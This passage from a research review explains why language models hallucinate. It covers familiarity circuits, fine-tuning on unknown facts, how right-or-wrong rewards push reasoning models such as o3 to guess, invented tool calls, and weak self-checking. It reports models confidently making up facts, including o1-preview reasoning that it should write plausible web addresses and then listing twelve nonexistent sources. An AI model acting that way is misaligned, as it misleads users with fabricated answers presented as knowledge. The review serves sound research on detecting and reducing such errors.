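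Yet one of those models, Qwen3-14B, answered only 16% of questions correctly even for the most popular tenth of the real names, and it confidently made up answers instead of abstaining. Only one of the twelve models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, abstained without being told to. The others had an internal signal that could have helped them abstain, but their training had apparently not connected the two.

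Gemma-4-12B declined to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names produced weaker signs of familiarity in its activity. The circuit in Claude would predict this pattern. A measure of familiarity separated these seven athletes from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.955. Among unfamiliar athletes, the AUROC was only about 0.6, so familiarity explained little about which of those questions the model answered.

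### Whether networks normally use these features

Steering can make a model do something without explaining why the model normally does it. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction about twice as large as the network's existing activity. A change of that size might affect parts of the network that the feature doesn't normally reach.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same features in Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the original results. The known-name feature separated known from unknown items with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-name feature did so with 0.745. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstentions from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown items.

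They then set the unknown-name feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text, but only at the last token of the name. Abstentions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was within the measurement's uncertainty, so there may have been no effect. Pushing the feature beyond its natural range at the same token raised abstentions by 12 points.

Another test compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. Across 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the network's entire activity at the name from the common version into the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

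These results are strong evidence that neither feature is the switch by itself. They are weaker evidence against a role for familiarity, because a network can spread that information over many features. Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its natural value from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the usual gap in abstentions. But the reverse change, which should have stopped the model from abstaining on unknown names, removed only 7% of the gap. In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the gap and the reverse removed 61%. Llama may have other ways of reaching the same decision, so blocking one makes little difference.

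Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. A probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about 50 fake items from questions about 50 real ones. But when the researchers steered the model using the average difference in activations between the two groups, it invented more answers. The cosine between a direction for detecting fake items and one that promotes refusals was only 0.12, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. It was the same in the base model, so recognising a fake item and declining to answer may already be largely separate after pre-training.

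That evidence has weaknesses. Many of the fake names, such as "Norlandia", sound invented, so a perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases. The cosine is also a poor guide to control, because Galeone and colleagues found similarly low values for behaviour that steering changes easily. They recovered much of the missing control by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, which raised abstentions from 13% to 60% on questions about plausibly worded fabricated facts, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora".

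Brzezinka used a single direction for familiarity in the newer Gemma-4-12B to raise the abstention rate from 24% to 100% on well-known names and lower it from 73% to zero on unknown ones. This confirms that familiarity can control the decision to answer in a 2026 model, though the objection about steering applies here too. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's (2026) replication on a Qwen model, where steering one feature did not improve calibration and removing several increased hallucination.

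The evidence best supports the view that familiarity influences whether these models answer, through several overlapping mechanisms that researchers have only partly traced. The detailed circuit comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered without a long chain of thought. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, so reasoning models may well keep the same recognition features.

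### How training produces confident answers

Confident errors can appear in pre-training, before a model has learned to act as an assistant. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter network on biographies of fictional people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a home city. No fact followed from any other, so the network had to memorise them.

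The network learned in three phases. It first learned how common each value was, for instance how many people came from Shanghai. Its performance then stopped improving while it developed the attention patterns needed to look up a person by name. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the network on people who never appeared in training. The best prediction for a stranger gives each possible birthplace a probability that matches how common it is, as the network had done in the first phase. But once the network began to learn individual facts, it also began to predict specific, wrong facts about strangers with too much confidence. The lookup method it had learned for familiar people also returned answers for unfamiliar ones.

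The network was still less confident about people it had not seen than about people it had, so its confidence carried some signal that a model could learn to use. The network was tiny, used artificial data and had no option to abstain, so the result shows how such errors can arise but not how often they arise this way in large models.

Fine-tuning can make matters worse, because some of the example answers contain facts the model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers in total. This gave four categories:

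- *Highly known*: the most likely answer was right with every set of examples.
- *Maybe known*: the most likely answer was right with some sets.
- *Weakly known*: the most likely answer was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- *Unknown*: none of the answers was right.

One unknown fact was the location of a place called Benedict. The correct answer was Hubbard County, but the model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

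Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If they stopped when performance on separate questions was best, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. If they continued until it had learned every example, accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

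accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* and *U* are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the set is known and half is unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 percentage points and learning the unknown half subtracts about 4.2.

The damage was greatest when all the examples were unknown. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly after training on only unknown facts or only maybe-known ones. None of the test questions appeared in training.

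| Test questions | Unknown facts, stopped early | Unknown facts, fully learned | Maybe-known facts, stopped early | Maybe-known facts, fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Highly known | 95.6 | 55.8 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Maybe known | 52.9 | 36.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 6.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

After fully learning the unknown examples, the model failed on over 40% of the questions it had previously got right with every set of examples. It also did worse on types of question absent from the fine-tuning. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could increase errors about who founded a company.

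Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Zucchet and colleagues found another possible cause. When they fine-tuned their network on facts about new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple feed-forward network without attention showed similar forgetting, so the new facts had apparently overwritten old ones.

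Both processes would lower accuracy in the same way, and Gekhman's main experiments can't distinguish them because the model answered every question. Kang and colleagues (2024) support the idea of a learned habit. They found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar facts in its fine-tuning examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which could contribute to either process.

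If examples can teach a model to guess, they should also be able to teach it to abstain. In the mixture that was half known and half unknown, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the replacement. The change removed more than half of the errors but also reduced the number of right answers by about seven per 100 questions.

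All of these figures come from one model and short questions. Even so, according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the lesson to Llama 3 by aligning the fine-tuning examples with what the models had learned in pre-training.

### Looking for a signal of truth

A network that recognises names might also contain a more useful signal of whether a particular answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an older Gemma chat model and found a feature that is active in text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activation before the model answered separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. This is far below the perfect separation of real and fake names that Galeone and colleagues reported, which makes sense because a model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong.

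Researchers have more often trained probes on answers already marked right or wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes trained on plain statements lost about 20% of their accuracy on statements containing negations, although some early results had suggested that one direction might indicate truth on any subject.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each probe on the other six. Probes for three sets of general factual questions worked fairly well on one another's questions. They did much worse on biology and mathematics, and probes for those subjects did badly on the other sets. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was mostly below 0.5. Training a probe on six sets at once and testing it on the seventh did not solve the problem.

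*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports an even worse result, with both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performing almost at random outside their training data, even on question-answering tasks with a similar structure. They had probably learned cues specific to each set of questions.

Yona and colleagues count this poor transfer as further evidence that networks often lack the information needed to detect errors. Azizian's results also allow a milder explanation, that the information is present but takes a different form in each subject, since probes worked better when trained on the subject being tested. Either way, a probe that catches errors in trivia may miss them in biology, so developers would need to test it separately on each kind of question.

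## September 2024 to 2025: reasoning models and the return of guessing

Reasoning models seemed to offer a more general check than a probe, because they can examine a possible answer in words before giving it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, early tests suggested that it hallucinated less than the company's standard model. Seven months later, a stronger reasoning model, o3, gave wrong answers about twice as often as o1 on questions about people. Researchers have since tried to establish whether the reasoning or the rewards that developers used in training caused this.

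### Early signs that reasoning helped

In its system card for o1-preview, a document describing the model's training and safety tests, OpenAI (2024) wrote that training taught the o1 models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. One might therefore expect such a model to notice when it is guessing, for example if it comes up with three different birthdays for the same person.

The first results fitted this expectation. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, so it attempted nearly everything. o1-preview got 42% right and 44% wrong, and left about 14% unanswered. On a test that asked for people's birthdays, GPT-4o guessed wrong 45% of the time and o1-preview 32%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggested that the o1 models may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer.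 The SimpleQA comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, though, because the question writers mostly kept questions that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

However, some people told OpenAI that o1-preview seemed to hallucinate more than GPT-4o. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias, some questions don't contain enough information and the right choice is "unknown". GPT-4o scored 97% on these and o1-preview scored 63%. When a user asked o1-preview for more references about brownies, it wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't retrieve web addresses and should write plausible ones. It then listed twelve sources that do not exist.

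OpenAI (2024) reported in December that the full version of o1 did better, scoring 96% on the same kind of BBQ question. o1 also gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test of publicly available facts about people.

### o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published PersonQA results for o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, along with updated figures for o1. The company describes accuracy as a share of attempted answers, but in that case right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%. The figures make more sense as shares of all questions. On that reading, the last three rows of this table follow from the first two:

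| | GPT-4o (Dec 2024) | o1 (Dec 2024) | o1 (Apr 2025) | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 55% | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (OpenAI's "hallucination rate") | 30% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Unanswered | 20% | 25% | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 38% | 27% | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 44% | 30% | 80% | 75% |

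o3 got more questions right than o1 but had almost stopped abstaining. For every 100 questions, it left 29 fewer unanswered, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. When it attempted a question, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4o had been. It had lost the caution that set o1 apart.

OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and called for more research into the cause. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models store less knowledge. The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 answered 49% of questions correctly and 51% incorrectly, compared with 47% and 44% for o1.

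The software developer Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and wondered whether the result deserved dozens of headlines. The result is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because all three newer models reason. The difference between o1 and o3 must therefore come from something else, such as how OpenAI trained them.

### How a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

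When a program checks a reasoning model's answers during training, the simplest scheme gives a response 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. "I don't know" never matches the key, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has a one in five chance of guessing the answer to a problem correctly. Guessing then earns 0.2 on average, and abstaining earns nothing. With a 1% chance, guessing would still earn 0.01 on average. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and the two are equal only if the guess has no chance of being right.

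A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes in the model. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm gives each response a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Say the model produces eight responses to our problem: three abstentions, four wrong guesses and one right guess. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right guess has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven has −0.38. The algorithm therefore discourages each abstention exactly as much as each wrong guess, and strongly encourages the right guess. Under this rule, an abstention can never have a positive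 advantage. If all five guesses had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

### Training away "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small open models. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and compared how often the models declined unanswerable questions before and after training. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

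One test problem describes a row of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, but the researchers deleted this condition, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Before training on mathematics, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%. None of the four trained models declined more than 16% of any of the three test sets. One set contained factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so the training had left the models with little tendency to abstain outside mathematics as well.

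Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved much less and needed a larger share of such problems. The training also reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% instead of 90% on school mathematics, and 50% instead of 57% on a set of 40 competition problems.

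The results for factual questions may be weaker than they look. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline anything outside mathematics would have scored just as well. A test that included both answerable questions about niche facts and unanswerable questions would show whether the models had learned to tell the two apart.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of abstention in a broader comparison. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science, on which developers explicitly train these models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

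The models may still detect that something is wrong. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Brzezinka found a similar gap between what models detect and how they answer when given fabricated names.

### Unstable training and false optima

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, proposed three further ways in which a right-or-wrong reward could cause hallucinations. The first concerns how noisy the training is. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer leaves the weights as they are and a right answer changes them by some amount *g*. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, then

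average change = *pg*

variance of the change = *p*(1 − *p*)|*g*|²

The standard deviation is therefore √((1 − *p*)/*p*) times the size of the average change. This factor is 1 when half the answers are right and about 10 when one in a hundred is. On hard problems, the model usually doesn't change at all and occasionally changes a lot, which makes training unstable.

Second, a model that rarely finds the right answer has to keep trying unlikely ones. Li and Ng argue that this forced randomness increases the risk of false statements. This explanation is doubtful, however, because Hu and colleagues cite studies in which basic reinforcement learning made a model's outputs less varied.

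The third problem is a false optimum. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, it always earns 0, so nothing in the training pushes it towards a different one. This better explains why training may fail to remove a confident error than why it would create one. None of the three arguments depends on a chain of thought, so they would apply equally to a model that answered at once.

Li and Ng tested whether training for reasoning increases hallucination by comparing reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. In one pair, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers 45.2% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the standard DeepSeek-V3 did so 53.0% of the time. On HaluEval, which asks a model to pick the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

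Some of these figures are questionable. One small reasoning model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would give 50%, so it may often have failed to give a usable choice. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three of the tests that Li and Ng used.

Their remedy is to reward true statements within the chain of thought. For questions that come with passages from Wikipedia, a second model checks each sentence of the chain and gives it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. Training adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. A chain with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral would add 0.25, whether or not the final answer was right. The algorithm also encourages supported sentences in responses that scored below average and discourages contradicted sentences in responses that scored above average.

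Li and Ng trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data did worse on both mathematics and HaluEval.

Researchers at Meta reached a similar result for long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). When they rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were true, it learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. A reward that also counted detail and relevance lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests and made the answers 23% more detailed.

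### Reasoning models that answer more questions correctly

Training for reasoning does not always make models worse at recalling facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that don't reason. They sorted the models by how developers had trained them. A complete pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning. Other developers use only one of the two stages. These are some of the results, as percentages of all questions answered correctly:

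| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
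| Examples only | Llama 3.3 70B and its DeepSeek-R1 version | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Examples only | Llama 3.1 8B and its DeepSeek-R1 version | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with both examples and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained only with reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and the five trained only on examples got worse on average. Combining both kinds of training also seemed to help calibration. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for a model trained with both, but rose by 0.042 for one trained only with reinforcement learning.

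Part of the decline in models with incomplete training pipelines comes from repeating flawed ideas and has little to do with memory. When researchers asked one such model for a line from a television series, it repeated an invented quotation in its chain of thought until it ran out of space, and never answered. This model repeated a flawed idea in 17.8% of its wrong responses on SimpleQA, compared with 5.6% for a model with complete training.

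Another limitation of these improvements is that Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy. A model that guesses more will get more questions right by luck, but it may also give more wrong answers. This happened between o1 and o3 on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose by two points and wrong answers by seven. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 4.7 points is good evidence that it could produce more facts than DeepSeek-V3, but doesn't show whether it hallucinated less.

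The comparison also can't isolate the effect of each training stage, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because they used finished models from different developers, whose data and settings also differed. Hu and colleagues regard the effect of training with both stages as unsettled, since Li and Ng found more hallucination even in models trained that way.

### Invented tools

The closest thing to a controlled test of reasoning itself examines a different kind of error. Language models can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, that a developer describes in the prompt. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also call tools they don't have. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools. In one test the prompt provided no tools, and in the other it provided only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.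 The hallucination rate was the share of responses in which the model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. Both had the same data, reward and settings, but only one had to write a chain of thought before acting.

| | No tool provided | Irrelevant tool provided | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
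| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The gap between the two copies is too large to dismiss, and the model's general ability to follow instructions hardly changed. But the copy that wrote a chain of thought also learned the task much better, so it may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that using tools is rewarded. Comparing the copies at a point where they had the same score on the task would help show whether the gap came from the chain of thought itself or from learning the task better.

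Reinforcement learning on school mathematics also made the model invent more tools, although the problems involved no tools. Turning on a finished model's thinking mode had a smaller effect. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it hardly changed with no tool but rose from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant one.

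Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate in the first test only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference tuning on examples of honest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Is it the reasoning or the reward?

A survey of work available by 30 August 2026 found no proof that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) set out what such a proof would need. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability that one specified intervention causes, and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability. The intervention has the harmful effect if

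Δ*R* > *δ*ᵣ and Δ*F* < −*δ*ᶠ

where the two *δ*s are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. A training experiment must start from a single model and hold all other training choices constant. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found none that met this standard, even when they dropped the requirements about thresholds and statistical uncertainty.

Yin's experiment comes close because it changed one thing, and the model became more capable and less reliable. But the model's error was inventing a tool, a faulty action that Yu and colleagues treat separately from a false statement about the world. Shi and colleagues also compared models before and after a single intervention, but they measured whether the models declined unanswerable questions, and a model can lose that ability without getting any answerable question wrong. The Olmo 3 training run also comes close, since mathematics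 improved and PopQA accuracy fell, but it was only one run, and accuracy also falls when a model abstains more.

The survey's finding therefore still holds, but it is mostly that nobody has done the relevant experiment. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that it does not show an absence of harm. They think there is better support for the narrower claim that rewards favour answering. To settle the question, they propose training copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards, keeping everything else the same and repeating the training several times.

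Present evidence suggests that reasoning models stopped abstaining mainly because of how they were rewarded. When Shi and colleagues rewarded abstention on a tenth of the problems, keeping the same training method and kind of reasoning, the models began to abstain again. Li and Ng, and the Meta researchers, also produced reasoning models that made fewer false statements by changing what they rewarded. These results would be hard to explain if reasoning itself destroyed the ability to admit ignorance.

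The effect of reasoning on its own is less clear. Switching on thinking in Qwen3-32B leaves the weights unchanged, so the reward cannot explain the difference between the two modes. Thinking raised accuracy on TriviaQA by four percentage points and both rates of tool hallucination by about four. The effect can be much larger during training, as Yin's two copies show. A chain of thought seems to help a model learn whatever behaviour is rewarded, and under a right-or-wrong reward that includes answering when it should abstain.

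## 2025: why checking its own reasoning does not expose the error

Rewarding guesses would do less harm if reasoning models could find their own mistakes before answering. They often try, writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in their chains of thought. These checks help in mathematics, but studies from 2025 and early 2026 found that they miss many incorrectly recalled facts and sometimes make a model more confident in them.

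### A check that uses the same memory

Suppose a model calculates that 17 × 24 is 398. It can check this by dividing 398 by 17, which doesn't give a whole number, so something must be wrong. The check would miss the mistake only if the model also got the division wrong and arrived at 24.

Suppose the model gives 1958 as the year a small university opened, when the right year is 1962. It can check the year only by answering the question a second time, and the same weights will probably produce 1958 again.

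If a model checks 100 wrong answers and produces the same wrong fact again in 80 cases, the check reveals no conflict in those 80 and can catch at most 20 errors. The model will probably correct fewer than 20, because its second answer may also be wrong, and it still has to choose between the two.

Repeating the check doesn't help much, because the weights stay the same and later checks mostly miss the same errors as the first. If the first check misses 80 of 100 errors, four more will still miss most of those 80. If each check instead had an independent 80% chance of missing any given error, all five would leave only about 33.

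### More time to think

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, studied whether thinking for longer helps models answer factual questions without search. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, including 800 from SimpleQA. To make a model think longer, they used its setting for thinking effort or length if it had one, and otherwise added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

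Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect on its accuracy on any of the three tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six percentage points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the lower limit had often cut their reasoning short. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

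Wrong answers often became more common. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, they rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by 12 for a small model based on DeepSeek-R1.

Thinking for longer changed how often the models hallucinated mostly by changing how willing they were to answer. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, 95% of its new hallucinations on SimpleQA were answers to questions it had previously left unanswered. Grok-3 mini became less willing to answer, and in 93% of the cases where longer thinking removed a hallucination, it abstained instead of answering correctly.

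Zhao and colleagues also read the chains of thought. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to say when AAAI, a society for AI researchers, had honoured a particular person. With little reasoning, it listed a few possibilities and abstained. With more, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the person's CV and a list on the society's website, neither of which it could open. It finally wrote that it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

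They call this confirmation bias because the model made up details that supported its first guess. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more words than at low effort. But most of the extra text came after the guess, when the model could have been looking for reasons to reject it.

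Independent attempts, which can't build on each other's guesses, worked better than one long chain of reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues took a majority vote among 15 such attempts, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 8 points, though again mostly because it abstained more often.

### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues proved that there is a limit to what a model can work out in this way. For a given question, let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking and *R* its final answer. Then

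*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. Without search, the model writes *T* using only what is already in its weights. Thinking can therefore lose information about the right answer but cannot create any.

If there are *m* equally likely answers, it follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*

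with abstentions counted as errors. For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5. If the model learned nothing about the date in training, it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. The true figure is worse, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time.

The proof does not rule out that thinking can recover facts stored in the weights that a quick answer misses. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20% with minimal thinking to 41% at its "low" setting, while its wrong answers fell from 25% to 15%. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* likewise reports that longer reasoning improved the factual accuracy of smaller models. Some thinking can evidently help, even if adding more soon stops improving the results.

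On a test of hard research questions, more thinking helped GPT-5 mini only when it could search for new information. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and reduced its wrong answers from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, it used nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens for no gain in accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

### How errors survive reflection

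Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed individual errors through long chains of thought. They asked the model about internet technical standards, which are public documents, so they could check every claim. Some questions were ordinary ones that the model got wrong, and others each contained about three planted false statements.

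Of 863 questions with planted errors, the model consistently hallucinated on 484 and consistently rejected the errors on only 92. The rest did not meet the researchers' standard for consistency. The researchers kept only the consistent cases, so their results describe errors that a model tends to repeat and give little indication of how common such errors are.

These are averages for each chain of thought:

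| | Correct answers | Hallucinations, ordinary questions | Hallucinations, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Times the model reflected on an earlier step | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

The model reflected about twice as often when it hallucinated on an ordinary question as when it answered correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection amplifies errors, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the model reflected more because the questions were harder for it. The table does show that the model expressed a good deal of doubt before giving answers that were wrong every time.

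Reflection also removed many errors. On the ordinary questions, the model corrected or rejected 54% of its own false claims, but about three per chain remained. On the questions with planted errors, it corrected or rejected 74% of the planted statements but only 44% of its own false claims. In some cases it noticed that a planted statement was false and then made up new facts to support it. The planted statements may have been easier to spot, but the difference is what we would expect if a model has trouble checking claims against the same memory that produced them.

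Lu and colleagues then tried to correct the error themselves by editing the chain of thought at one of three points, the earliest near the source of the mistake, and letting the model continue from there. Early edits had more effect than late ones. The model accepted 72% of the edits, but the hallucination disappeared in only 22.5% of cases. In one case, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that had followed from the original error, but a later mistake still led to a wrong answer. Editing the chain does not change the model's weights, so the model can still produce related errors.

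### Signals that a chain of thought hides

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that writing out the reasoning often makes a model's mistakes harder for an outside detector to find. They asked a model when the Earth is closest to the Sun. It wrongly answered summer, both with and without a chain of thought. A detector gave the short answer a high hallucination score, but only an average one when reasoning came before it.

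Cheng and colleagues first saw the effect on multiple-choice questions, where they used the probability of the chosen answer to tell right answers from wrong ones. With a chain of thought, a small Llama model's accuracy on school science questions rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, but its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.77.

This is partly because, once a model has argued for answer B, "B" becomes very likely as the next token whether or not the argument is sound. *Multiple Choice Questions (2025)* offers the same explanation for its finding that confidence can rise even when the reasoning doesn't help the model choose. Another, less worrying cause may be that reasoning corrects the easy mistakes and leaves the ones that are harder to detect.

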